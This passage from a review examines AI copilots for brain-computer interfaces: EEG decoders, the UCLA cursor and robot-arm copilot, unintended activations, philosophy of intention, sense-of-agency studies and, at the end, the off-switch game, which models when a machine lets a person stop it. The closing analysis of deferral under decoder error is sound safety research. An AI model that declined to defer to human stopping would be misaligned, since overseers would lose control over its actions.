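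Several shared-control systems have no such option. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal is one of a known set, and their robot moves to a position that suits all the goals even when the user gives no input. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) works without a list of goals by training software to adjust the user's actions as little as possible while meeting some general constraints. This helps with unusual goals, but the software still has to detect whether the user is giving a command.

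In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy people chose an object by looking at it for three seconds, then chose "Place" or "Use" by imagining a movement of the left or right arm. The software accepted a choice after three matching predictions in a row, and a trained model moved the robot. Participants completed nearly all the tasks. Until the software had accepted an action, looking away cancelled the selection. After that, looking away made the robot carry out the opposite action. This corrects the mistake when the decoder has confused left with right, but someone who no longer wants either action gets the other one instead.

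A simpler safeguard is to let the machine steer but let the user decide whether anything moves. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), Collier, Narayan and Admoni blended the user's and the machine's input only for the direction of movement. The user's joystick set the speed, so letting go of it stopped the arm. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020), Zeng, Shen and colleagues used the user's gaze to set the direction, and the arm's speed depended on the EEG decoder's estimate of the probability that the user was imagining a movement. A joystick at rest gives a clear zero, but an EEG decoder has to detect that the user is idle, which makes it prone to the same errors as brain-operated switches.

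### How much control users want

Even when the machine guesses correctly, users may not want as much help as it can give. Collier and colleagues had 24 people grasp objects with a robot arm at different values of *α*. More autonomy improved their performance but lowered their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. They also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

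Javdani and colleagues found a similar tendency. Their ten participants grasped objects faster and with less input when the robot helped towards all the goals at once than when it waited to be confident about one. But they tended to prefer the robot that waited, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant preferring that robot, though the difference from neutral was not statistically significant with so few people. One participant was faster with the more active robot but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

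Users don't always prefer control to performance, however. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students try a timid robot, which never took over completely, and an aggressive one, which took over as soon as its confidence passed a low threshold. Some tasks were harder than others, and in half of the tasks they had the robot head for the wrong object. On hard tasks where the robot was right, all the students preferred aggressive help. When it was wrong, they clearly preferred timid help. On easy tasks where it was right, they disagreed, and some accepted a slightly slower result to feel more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa think differences in task difficulty explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions.

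In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rank imaginary household robots for different tasks. Participants put more weight on keeping control when the task was riskier, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. They also expected to feel much more in control of an autonomous robot they had taught than of one a manufacturer had programmed. All of them were under 35 and had little experience with robots, so their answers may not match those of someone who depends on one every day.

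Most of this evidence comes from people who could use a joystick or their own arms. For someone with a weak decoder, nearly every task is hard. The two participants in the grasping study rated the cube task's difficulty at about 8 out of 10 without help and 4 with it, and never complained that the help interfered with what they meant to do.

Fatigue probably shifts the preference further towards autonomy. The wheelchair drivers could not concentrate for long without a rest, and Harrell's speech signal tended to weaken when he seemed tired. A user might want to steer every movement in the morning and hand most of the work to the machine by evening. But none of these experiments measured how preferences change over a day, and the three-week study suggests that saving effort doesn't always make people more satisfied.

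A fixed *α* can't suit both times of day. Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial to change *α* whenever they liked. A paralysed user would need another way to adjust it.

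## The UCLA copilot for a cursor and a robot arm

A copilot is an AI component that guesses what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built two copilots for people who control devices by EEG, one for a computer cursor and one for a robot arm. They hoped the copilots would make up for the weak signals recorded through the skull. Lee, Lee and colleagues described the system in a 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. The final version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025.

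Four people completed the study. One of them, known as S2, had a spinal cord injury and couldn't move his legs. The other three had no paralysis. Each person steered with four actions:

| Direction | S2 | Participants without paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Attempt to move the left leg | Move the left hand |
| Right | Attempt to move the right leg | Move the right hand |
| Up | Attempt to move both legs | Move both hands |
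| Down | Keep still | Move the feet |

### A decoder trained to ignore the eyes

Twenty times a second, a neural network examined the latest second of EEG. The researchers had trained it to tell the four actions apart, but they didn't use its final answer. Instead, they passed the features it had computed to a Kalman filter, a method for tracking something that changes over time by combining a prediction with each new measurement. Here the filter tracked the cursor's movement:

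*ŝ*ₜ = *Aŝ*ₜ₋₁ + *K*(*y*ₜ − *CAŝ*ₜ₋₁)

Here *ŝ* is the estimated movement, and the filter uses *A* to predict how it will continue. The network's features are *y*, *C* gives the features that the predicted movement should produce, and *K* sets how much the difference between the actual and expected features changes the estimate. Suppose the filter predicts a leftward speed of 4 centimetres a second, the new features indicate 2, and *K* moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards 2. The cursor then moves at 3.5 centimetres a second, so one odd reading changes its speed only slightly.

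EEG signals drift, so the decoder had to adapt during use. The researchers froze the neural network after training and updated only the filter, assuming that the user was always trying to reach the target on the screen. If the target lay 15 units to the right and 35 units up, the software gave "right" a probability of 30% and "up" 70%, and adjusted the filter to match. This worked well over several weeks, although they had to retrain S2's network twice and dropped one day when he had strong phantom pain. At home, however, the target would be unknown. The software would have to infer the user's intention before updating the filter, and wrong inferences would make the decoder worse.

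Eye movements caused a different problem. They produce electrical signals that reach the EEG electrodes, and a person who wants to move a cursor left usually also looks left. A network could therefore score well by detecting where the user was looking, but it would then move the cursor whenever the user glanced around the screen.

To prevent this, Lee and colleagues first trained a temporary decoder on about 20 minutes of prompted actions. They then gave participants a task that separated the action from the direction of gaze. For example, the words "Left leg" might appear in a box at the upper right, so S2 would look there while attempting to move his left leg. On the next trial, the same words might appear at the bottom. The cursor moved towards the box if the decoder detected an attempt to move the left leg, and away from it if the decoder detected an attempt to move the right leg. Because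 gaze direction didn't predict the correct action, a new network trained on these recordings had to rely on something else. The researchers also left out the electrodes closest to the eyes.

They then tried to work out the box's position from the network's features. They were right 8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They also couldn't predict the eye position measured by an eye tracker. This is good evidence that the cursor responded to the participants' movements or attempted movements and not to their gaze.

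### Resting as a command

The decoder had no output for "no command", and resting was S2's command for "down". If he rested for a second and a half, the cursor, at its top speed of 5.84 centimetres a second, would move from the middle of the screen to the target at the bottom.

The other participants didn't use rest as a command, but their networks had no class for it either. The researchers asked these participants to relax for two seconds between prompts and didn't train the networks to recognise those pauses. The decoder therefore had to treat rest as one of the four movements or a mixture of them, much like the decoder trained only on left and right.

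This made it hard to stop the cursor. Participants selected a target by keeping the cursor over it for half a second, and S2 couldn't do that by doing nothing.

### Pulling the cursor towards a target

The cursor task had eight targets in a circle and one in the centre. The copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the target that the participant was supposed to reach. From the movement so far, it gave each of the nine targets a "charge" between 0 and 1. Each target then pulled on the cursor like an electric charge:

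pull of target *i* = *kcᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p*) / (‖*pᵢ* − *p*‖² + *ε*)

Here *cᵢ* is the target's charge, *pᵢ* its position and *p* the cursor's position. The constant *k* sets the overall strength, and *ε* prevents division by zero. Ignoring *ε*, the strength of the pull is proportional to the charge divided by the distance. A target 2 centimetres away with a charge of 0.5 pulls twice as hard as a target 8 centimetres away with a charge of 1. The cursor moved at 0.6 times the user's decoded velocity plus 0.3 times the sum of the nine pulls.

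Lee and colleagues trained the copilot by reinforcement learning, rewarding it at each step for bringing the cursor closer to the correct target. Training took 1.2 million steps. At 20 steps a second, a person would have had to steer for almost 17 hours, so the researchers simulated the decoder's output instead. Their simulated user took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to change direction, often set off at the wrong angle, and moved with some random noise.

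However, the simulated user always wanted one of the nine targets. The copilot could in principle have set all nine charges to zero and left the cursor alone, but that was never the right response.

With real users, the copilot made S2's rate of hitting targets 3.9 times as high and that of the other participants 2.1 times as high, according to the published figures quoted in the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration*. The gains in the preprint were slightly larger, at 4.3 and 2.3 times. Nearly all the improvement came after the cursor had reached the target. In the preprint's figures, the median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time needed to reach the target didn't change significantly. The target's pull seems to have served as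 the stop command that the decoder lacked.

The hit rate doesn't include wrong selections, because only the prompted target could end a trial. If the cursor rested on another target for half a second, the participant only lost time. On a web page, the same mistake would open the wrong link, and a copilot that holds the cursor on targets could make such mistakes more common.

Lee and colleagues point out that the copilot must have inferred the right goal on every successful trial, since the cursor would not have reached it otherwise. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how often the copilot pulled the cursor towards a wrong target along the way or what happened in failed trials.

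### Nearness in place of intent

The robot-arm copilot was much simpler. A camera filmed the table, and an object-recognition model found the coloured blocks and the crosses where they belonged. The user steered the arm in two dimensions above the table. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of the centre of a block, it picked the block up. When it carried a block that close to a free cross, it put the block down. A five-second lock-out followed each action.

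If the arm is close enough to a block, the software acts as though the user had asked for it. The rule does not estimate what the user wants.

To test the copilot, the researchers set out four blocks in one row and four crosses in another, and told participants which block to move to which cross. They had 40 seconds of steering time to pick up the block and another 40 to place it. For comparison, participants did the same task without the copilot by hovering. If the arm stayed within 6 centimetres of one spot for four seconds, it lowered itself there and tried to pick up or place a block. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* gives the number of successes:

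| Participant | Hovering | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| H1 | 10 of 32 (31%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| H2 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| H4 | 12 of 32 (38%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |

S2's brain signals must have contributed to his ten successes in 32 trials. An arm that always moved a random block to a random cross would have been right only about twice, since there were 16 possible pairs. If he was equally good at reaching the right block and the right cross, he reached each about 56% of the time. He still failed in more than two-thirds of the trials, and the count doesn't separate those in which the arm took the wrong block from those in which he ran out of time.

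Part of the improvement may come from how hard the task was without the copilot. Hovering for four seconds is especially difficult for someone whose decoder can't hold the arm still, and even when S2 managed it, the arm might come down beside the block. The copilot removed the wait and also corrected the gripper's position. If participants could have triggered a grasp by clenching the jaw, as in the household robot study, the experiment would have shown how much each change helped.

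The drawback of removing the wait is that the arm can no longer pass over a block without taking it. The blocks stood about 13 centimetres apart, and the arm would act within a zone about 5 centimetres wide around each one. An arm that crossed the row at a random point would therefore pick up a block about 39% of the time.

The layout of the table also meant that the arm could have moved a block to a cross while S2 was not paying attention. He had chosen "up" to mean away from the robot's base, so resting moved the arm towards the base. This was harmless with an empty gripper, because the arm would stop at the near edge of its workspace, where there were no blocks. But each block had a cross almost directly between it and the base, about 28 centimetres away. If S2 picked up a block and then rested, and the decoder correctly detected that he was still, the arm could reach that cross in about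 five seconds. By then the lock-out would be over, and the copilot would put the block down. The smooth movement would look intentional to an observer, even though S2 was doing nothing.

### Counting the actions nobody meant

In a longer task, Lee and colleagues scattered four blocks and four crosses over the table and gave participants a random list of four moves to complete in order. S2 completed seven of these sequences with 93% of his blocks in the right place, which would be 26 of 28, and his median time was 392 seconds. The other participants finished with all their blocks on the right crosses, in a median time of 136 seconds.

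UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that S2 couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot. But the supplement lists only one set of sequence trials for each person, so the claim is probably based on his result of 0 out of 32 with single blocks.

The final position of the blocks can hide many mistakes, because participants could correct them. If the arm picked up the wrong block, they were to put it back where it had been, and if it put a block on the wrong cross, they could pick it up again. The researchers therefore also measured the edit distance between the actions they requested and the actions the arm performed. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.

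Suppose a participant has to move the yellow block to the orange cross, which takes two actions:

| What the arm does | Edit distance | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up yellow, places it on orange | 0 | Correct |
| Picks up red, puts it back, picks up yellow, places it on orange | 2 | Correct |
| Picks up yellow, places it on blue, picks it up again, places it on orange | 2 | Correct |
| Picks up yellow, passes over orange without stopping, returns and places it | 0 | Correct |

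The edit distance captures the unintended pickup in the second row, which the final position doesn't show. It is the study's closest equivalent to a count of false activations. But it can't show whether the decoder misread the user, the arm happened to pass over the red block, or the user forgot which block came next. It also doesn't capture the missed command in the last row.

The preprint also reports that most actions in the sequences were either correct or corrected an earlier mistake. This measure is generous. If a participant made the eight necessary moves, three mistakes and three corrections, 79% of the actions would be correct or corrective, even though six of the 14 would have been unnecessary.

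The researchers logged three errors caused by the copilot's own rule. In four of S2's seven sequences, they used an earlier version, in which the arm acted only if it was within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross and that object also had the highest score. The score combined the object's distance with the angle between the decoded direction of movement and the direction to the object. Twice, the arm reached a cross and failed to put the block down, with logged time differences of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once, it failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one instead. Lee and colleagues kept these trials in the results because the errors had made S2's performance look worse.

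Nearness alone worked better in the experiment, although direction ought to be useful evidence, since someone who wants a block will usually steer towards it. This may be because the decoded direction at any moment depends on a few noisy readings, while the arm's position is the result of all the steering so far. Crossing the 28 centimetres between a block and a cross takes more than 100 readings even at full speed, and many of their errors cancel out. Nearness is still a poor guide when the user has steered the arm to a place for some other reason.

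### A test in which everyone wanted something

Whenever the system was running, every participant had a goal that the researchers had given them from a short list. Each single-block trial started with the press of a button. The experiment could therefore show whether the copilot helped people do what they were asked to do, but not how often the arm would pick something up when the user wanted nothing.

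The researchers could easily have tested this by having a participant wear the cap and watch television for an hour, with the arm switched on and the blocks on the table, and counting the pickups. They could also have asked participants to push a block aside or point at one, neither of which was on the copilot's list.

The evidence about paralysed users comes from one man, S2. Lee and colleagues tried the system with three other people with spinal cord injuries. Two showed too little change in their EEG when they attempted to move their legs, and the researchers didn't look for other actions that might have worked better. The third could control a cursor but left for personal reasons. S2 was paralysed only from the waist down. The researchers caution that people with ALS, many of whom need such a device more than he did, may not produce strong enough signals when they attempt to move.

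In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández notes that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks weren't meant to resemble daily life. The lack of a control group matters less than the other two points, at least for the single-block task, because every participant did it both with and without the copilot, in random order. However, participants knew which version they were using.

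Lee and colleagues write that in a task without a structured goal, such as drawing freely with a cursor, the system "simplifies to a traditional BMI", a brain-machine interface in which the decoder alone controls the device.

This is right if the copilot has nothing to act on. If the camera finds no blocks, the arm goes where the user steers it. But the copilot responds to the objects on the table, not to the user's purpose. Someone who wants to trace a shape in the air above four blocks has no structured goal, and the arm will still grab any block it comes close to. For the cursor, the software would have to detect that the user was drawing and switch off the pull of every button on the screen, which it was not trained to do.

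Even a perfect switch to ordinary decoding wouldn't help a user who wanted nothing at all. S2's ordinary decoder turned rest into "down".

### Copilots that use language and vision models

More recent copilots can propose goals that nobody programmed in advance. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests what the user might want to do next, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. Twelve people tried the system with a joystick. The robot helped only when it was at least 80% confident in one goal, and its own command then made up a tenth of the movement. If the user's input pointed away from every proposed goal, the robot gave back full control and the language model suggested new goals.

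This is a "none of these" option, which the UCLA copilots lacked. It works best when the possible goals all lie on one side of the robot hand. If three objects are evenly spaced around the hand on a table, every direction is within 60 degrees of one of them, so no steering movement would count as pointing away from all three.

The software is also less likely to help with unusual actions. It gets many suggestions at a time from the language model and drops any that appear only once. If twelve suggestions are to open the oven, seven are to pick up the sponge and one is to move the mustard, a user who wants to move the mustard gets no help until the next round.

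Fu and colleagues compared their system with two others, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER also guesses the user's goal, but then carries out the whole action by itself. It often guessed wrong, and users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". SAPS blends the user's joystick input with commands from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Users told it their goal aloud, yet some said it "often resisted their inputs". *SAPS* (2026) acknowledges that the method can fail when the model is confidently wrong, because it has no explicit estimate of what the user intends. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred Fu and colleagues' system. With it, they were about as fast as when steering without help, but spent less time on the joystick.

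A joystick signal is far clearer than EEG, so these results are weak evidence of how often the same copilots would misjudge a brain signal. In *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models*, Plashchinsky (2026) connected EEG directly to a language model. The model receives brain activity from one of four imagined movements and a written instruction that gives each movement a meaning, such as "forward" for the left hand. The four movements can be assigned to seven possible drone commands in 840 ways. In tests on existing recordings from the four of nine people whose data suited the decoder best, the model predicted 90% of the command parts correctly.

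That figure overstates the system's accuracy on whole commands. Each command has three parts, for movement forwards or backwards, turning and height, and most parts are neutral. A model that always predicted "neutral" would score 71%. Since a wrong command differs from the right one in only one or two parts, 90% accuracy on the parts means that roughly 15% to 30% of whole commands would be wrong. The system also has no idle class. One of the seven commands tells the drone to hover, but in 360 of the 840 assignments, no imagined movement stands for hovering. A user who imagines nothing still produces EEG, which the model has to turn into a command.

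When the robot does more by itself, each decoding error has larger consequences. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy people operate robots in a simulated kitchen at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the user chose a food or drink by imagined movement, with EEG as the only input device, and the robot fetched it without further input. At the middle level, the user chose each object by eye and each action by EEG. People generally preferred full automation because it was less work, but the middle level was more reliable when the EEG decoding was poor, since a misread signal could spoil only one step. Users could clench their jaw to cancel a choice before the robot acted on it.

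High completion rates can hide such errors. In the augmented-reality study by Zhang and colleagues, participants completed nearly every task, but the decoder was only 70% accurate in offline tests and 86% in live use, where looking away to correct a choice helped raise the figure. Participants knew what they were supposed to do and could try again, so a wrong choice usually delayed the task rather than making it fail.

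Changing only the brain signal is a better way to test whether a copilot follows the user. Li and colleagues did this in 30 of the simulated grasping scenes described earlier, replacing the monkey's signal with one recorded while it was aiming in a different direction. In 16 scenes, the new signal pointed to another cube. The robot went for that cube in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three, so it was clearly following the signal and not just picking a likely object.

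In the remaining 14 scenes, the new signal pointed to an empty part of the table. The researchers set these scenes aside because they couldn't show a switch from one cube to another. These scenes are the closest any of these experiments came to a user who wants something that isn't on the list.

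## What a decoded signal shows about what a person wants

Suppose a woman who speaks through an implant hears that her brother will miss dinner again, and the device says "don't bother coming". Any of four claims about her might be true:

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could be true without the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity occurred that the decoder turns into these words | The recording | She was remembering a line from a film |
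| She was inclined to say them | Signs of preparation, or the words in her inner speech | She felt like saying them but decided not to |
| She meant the device to say them | An attempt to speak, a password or a confirmation | She meant it in anger and regretted it at once |
| She would stand by them on reflection | What she says or does about it later | |

Electrodes directly measure only brain activity, so any conclusion about what the person wants is an inference. At home, no researcher has told the user what to do, so the software has to infer the intended command by itself.

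### Desire, commitment and endorsement

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that an intention is a commitment within a plan, and that no combination of desires and beliefs amounts to one. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. But intending to do both would be irrational, because a plan that contains both can't succeed.

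People also choose one of several options they like equally. If a user likes tea and coffee equally and has just decided on tea, software with a perfect model of the user's tastes would still give each drink a 50% probability. A copilot that relies on what the user usually likes is estimating desires, so it needs other evidence of the decision.

Even effort towards a goal doesn't prove that the person intends to reach it. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Bratman says that a player who hits the first target through skill hits it intentionally, but can't have intended to hit that particular target. The player was trying just as hard to hit the other one, so they would have had to intend to hit both, which they knew was impossible. A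 decoder could correctly detect effort towards both targets, but software would be wrong to add both to the player's plan.

*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) argues that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs rather than a separate state. On that view, the woman meant to give a command if she wanted her brother to hear the words and believed that trying to say them would make the device speak. A speech decoder doesn't detect that belief either, so the engineering problem is much the same whether or not intention is a separate state.

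A person may also firmly intend to do something later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes buying flour and eggs in order to bake from turning on the oven the following week. If a user has decided to call the doctor tomorrow, it would be a mistake for the device to call now.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt examined whether people endorse the desires they act on. As Sider summarises his terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a desire to have a particular desire lead to action. Frankfurt's example is an addict who takes a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such a person can describe the craving as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt calls someone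 a "wanton" if they have no preference about which of their desires they act on.

If the unwilling addict told a robot to fetch the drug, a decoder could detect both the craving and the command correctly, and the addict would still not endorse the result. More electrodes wouldn't solve this, because the addict's own hand would have fetched the drug too. This doesn't mean the robot should refuse. People who can move are free to do things they will regret, and a device that held back every command its user might later disown would take away that freedom.

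### Whether thinking becomes doing

*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) asks who is responsible when the evidence for a command is unclear. In its hypothetical example, Bob moves a robot arm by vividly imagining the movement. During an argument the arm punches a man, and Bob says he didn't intend it. If Bob had used his own arm, few people would believe him. With the robot arm, he may have pictured the punch involuntarily, or the decoder may have mistaken a vague impulse for a command.

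Rainey and colleagues point out that a person holding an object can vividly imagine throwing it and easily refrain, because throwing it takes a further decision. In some BCIs, imagining the movement is enough to trigger the action. These BCIs lack what the researchers call the "I" factor, which is whatever turns a plan into action. For example, someone reading the newspaper may intend to make coffee the whole time, then at some point get up and make it. Nobody knows what changes in the brain at that point, so the researchers expect a limit on how much control any BCI can offer, however skilled its user.

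They also doubt that users of brain-controlled limbs could always veto a movement, and quote the ethicist Glannon's remark that it is unclear how someone could cancel a movement that EEG already predicts. Players in the Berlin stop-signal experiment did cancel such movements, which partly answers this doubt. But they did so by not moving their own leg, which wouldn't stop a robot arm that had already started.

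Rainey and colleagues think that BCI users should mostly be as responsible as anyone else. Limited control reduces a person's responsibility, but users know that their control is limited, so using the device at all may be reckless. They resolve this conflict by asking whether the person needs the device. Nina can't get around without her brain-controlled wheelchair, while Rick uses one for fun. If each hits a bystander by accident, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk. Nina is blameless if the chair malfunctioned, but not if she ignored an obvious chance of hitting someone.

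The law may not treat either accident as an action. Legal definitions of an action often require a willed bodily movement, and a BCI user can operate a device while lying completely still. Taken literally, such a definition would excuse even someone who used a robot arm to hurt another person on purpose. Rainey and colleagues want lawmakers to broaden the definition. But the law normally doesn't hold people responsible for their thoughts, and a rule covering mental acts with outside effects would make BCI users responsible for some of theirs. Limiting the rule to mental acts the user can control would help, but a court would then have to decide whether Bob could have avoided picturing the punch.

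Researchers also disagree about whether BCI users act in the ordinary sense. Most people raise an arm directly, while a BCI user raises a robot arm by doing something else, such as imagining a movement. Rainey and colleagues compare this to catching a ball with a net and regard it as a complicated use of a tool. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues that present BCIs do not translate thought into action, because what they produce does not meet the conditions for intentional physical action under either causal or non-causal theories.

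Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, takes a position between these two, arguing that some BCI outputs are voluntary but unintentional. In Mehta's example, Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, is playing chess through his implant and imagines moving a pawn one square, then two, before choosing. If the decoder responds to the move he was only considering, he imagined it voluntarily and wanted to play chess, but he didn't intend that move. Mehta argues that a higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because the vividness of mental images varies greatly between people and doesn't reliably indicate intention.

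The example fits some decoders better than others. Arbaugh moves a cursor, so he has to steer it to the pawn and select the piece, and merely considering a move wouldn't do that. A decoder that identified whole goals, such as "move this pawn", would be much more likely to mistake a move he was considering for a command.

Mehta also says that no known neural marker separates considering an imagined movement from imagining it in order to act. Two months later, the Stanford team published its evidence for the motor-intent dimension, but that dimension doesn't help when the commands are imagined, as in the case Mehta describes.

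According to the review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, some ethicists hold users responsible for unintended actions, just as drivers are responsible for their cars and owners for their dogs. Others treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the worry that BCI users may deserve more blame than other people because of factors beyond their control. For example, if two people imagined the same punch, only the one with a robot arm would hit someone.

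The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey that found strong support for holding users responsible. In another study it describes, users tended to deny responsibility for actions that failed or did harm. They may have been making excuses, or they may have known better than the public how often the device misread them.

Deciding who is responsible doesn't show what the user wanted. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that they did everything they could to prevent. Similarly, a court could reasonably hold the woman responsible for the sentence her implant produced. But an engineer who used it as an example of what she wants to say would be training the decoder on a mistake.

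### Feeling in control of a cursor

One obvious way to find out whether a user caused an action is to ask them afterwards. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) tested what such answers depend on. Fifteen healthy people moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the left or right hand, and an arrow showed them which way to move it. In some trials the software delayed the cursor's response or reversed its direction. In others it moved the cursor at random, regardless of the brain signal. After each trial, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they felt in control of the cursor.

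| What the cursor did | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoder at once | 84% |
| Followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved in the opposite direction to the decoder's output | 20% to 34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% on average, with wide variation between people |

The decoder worked about equally well in all these conditions, so differences in brain control don't explain the answers. The answers depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the arrow's direction. When it did so for roughly two-thirds of a trial, participants were about as likely to say yes as no, even if the movement was random. After Evans and colleagues accounted for this, the decoder's performance explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. If the decoder was mostly wrong and the software reversed its output, people could feel in control of a movement that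 went against their own decoded signal.

A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the cursor was following the person's brain. The answer was "yes" 84% of the time when the cursor was following it and 39% of the time when it wasn't, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a probability of 50% to 68%. A "yes" would be even weaker evidence with a copilot such as UCLA's, which pulls the cursor towards likely targets, because even movement that the user didn't cause would often go the right way.

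The participants were beginners using EEG, and the researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't learn to control the cursor. Experienced users with implants might be better judges. But the reliance on visible results isn't limited to beginners or to BCIs. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, an interview study, users felt they had caused an action when the output matched what they had in mind. *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* describes a similar effect with people's own hands, when a virtual-reality display showed the hand halfway between its real position and where it should have been.

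In Evans and colleagues' experiment, the arrow fixed the goal in advance, so the result shows that people can be wrong about what caused a movement, but not that they change their minds about what they wanted. Such a change may be more likely when someone hasn't decided yet. A user hesitating between tea and coffee might see the robot reach for the coffee and accept this as their own choice.

If people often adopt the machine's choice as their own, their approval becomes weaker evidence of what they wanted beforehand. Suppose a user approves 95% of the actions they already wanted and 20% of the others. If the software estimated a 50% chance that the user wanted an action, approval would raise that estimate to 83%. If the user instead approved 70% of the actions they hadn't wanted, because they readily adopt the machine's choices, approval would raise it to only 58%. Software that learned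 from these approvals would come to treat its own guesses as the user's preferences. Adopting a choice isn't always harmful, since the user may be happy with the result, but their approval doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Researchers in AI safety have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a machine acts for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described it as a cooperative game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goals, but only the person knows them. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as the person acts. If the person reaches past the sugar for the salt, for instance, goals that involve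 salt become more likely.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game to analyze when a machine should let a person stop it. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person, but isn't sure whether *U* is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the machine considers possible. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the person is reliable, they allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so the result is max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. That is never less than *U* and never less than 0. Its average can't be less than the average of either, and therefore

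E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting for a reliable person is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a positive and a negative *U*. If all the probability is on one sign, waiting only matches the better option, because the model includes no penalty for waiting.

Let *B* be the average benefit of the action, counting cases where it would do harm as zero, and *H* the average harm, counting cases where it would do good as zero. Acting at once is worth *B* − *H*. Waiting is worth *B*, because the person says "no" exactly when the action would do harm.

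### When the machine misreads the "no"

The proof assumes that the person judges correctly and that the machine receives the answer correctly. A BCI may fail at the second part even when the person is completely sure. Suppose the decoder turns a share *n* of the person's "no" answers into "yes", and a share *m* of the "yes" answers into "no". Waiting is then worth

(1 − *m*)*B* − *nH*

If the decoder misreads only "no" answers, waiting can't be worse than acting at once, because it prevents at least some of the harm. But waiting is worse than switching off when *nH* is greater than *B*, as in the earlier email example. If the decoder also misreads "yes" answers, waiting can be worse than acting at once. With an average benefit of 0.9 and an average harm of 0.5, acting at once is worth 0.4, and waiting for a perfectly read answer is worth 0.9. If the decoder misreads 40% of "yes" answers and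 40% of "no" answers, waiting is worth only 0.34.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for imperfect answers when the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

*π* is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′ measures how quickly *π* rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the answer overrides the machine's best guess. Uncertainty and well-informed answers favour waiting, while a strong prior opinion and frequent overruling count against it.

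The same formula can account for misreading. If the decoder flips a share *ε* of all answers, the probability that the machine receives permission becomes *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*π*. This multiplies the first term by 1 − 2*ε*, so 80% of it remains when 10% of answers are flipped and 20% remains when 40% are flipped. If overruling is rare without misreading, the flips also make it more common, which increases the second term.

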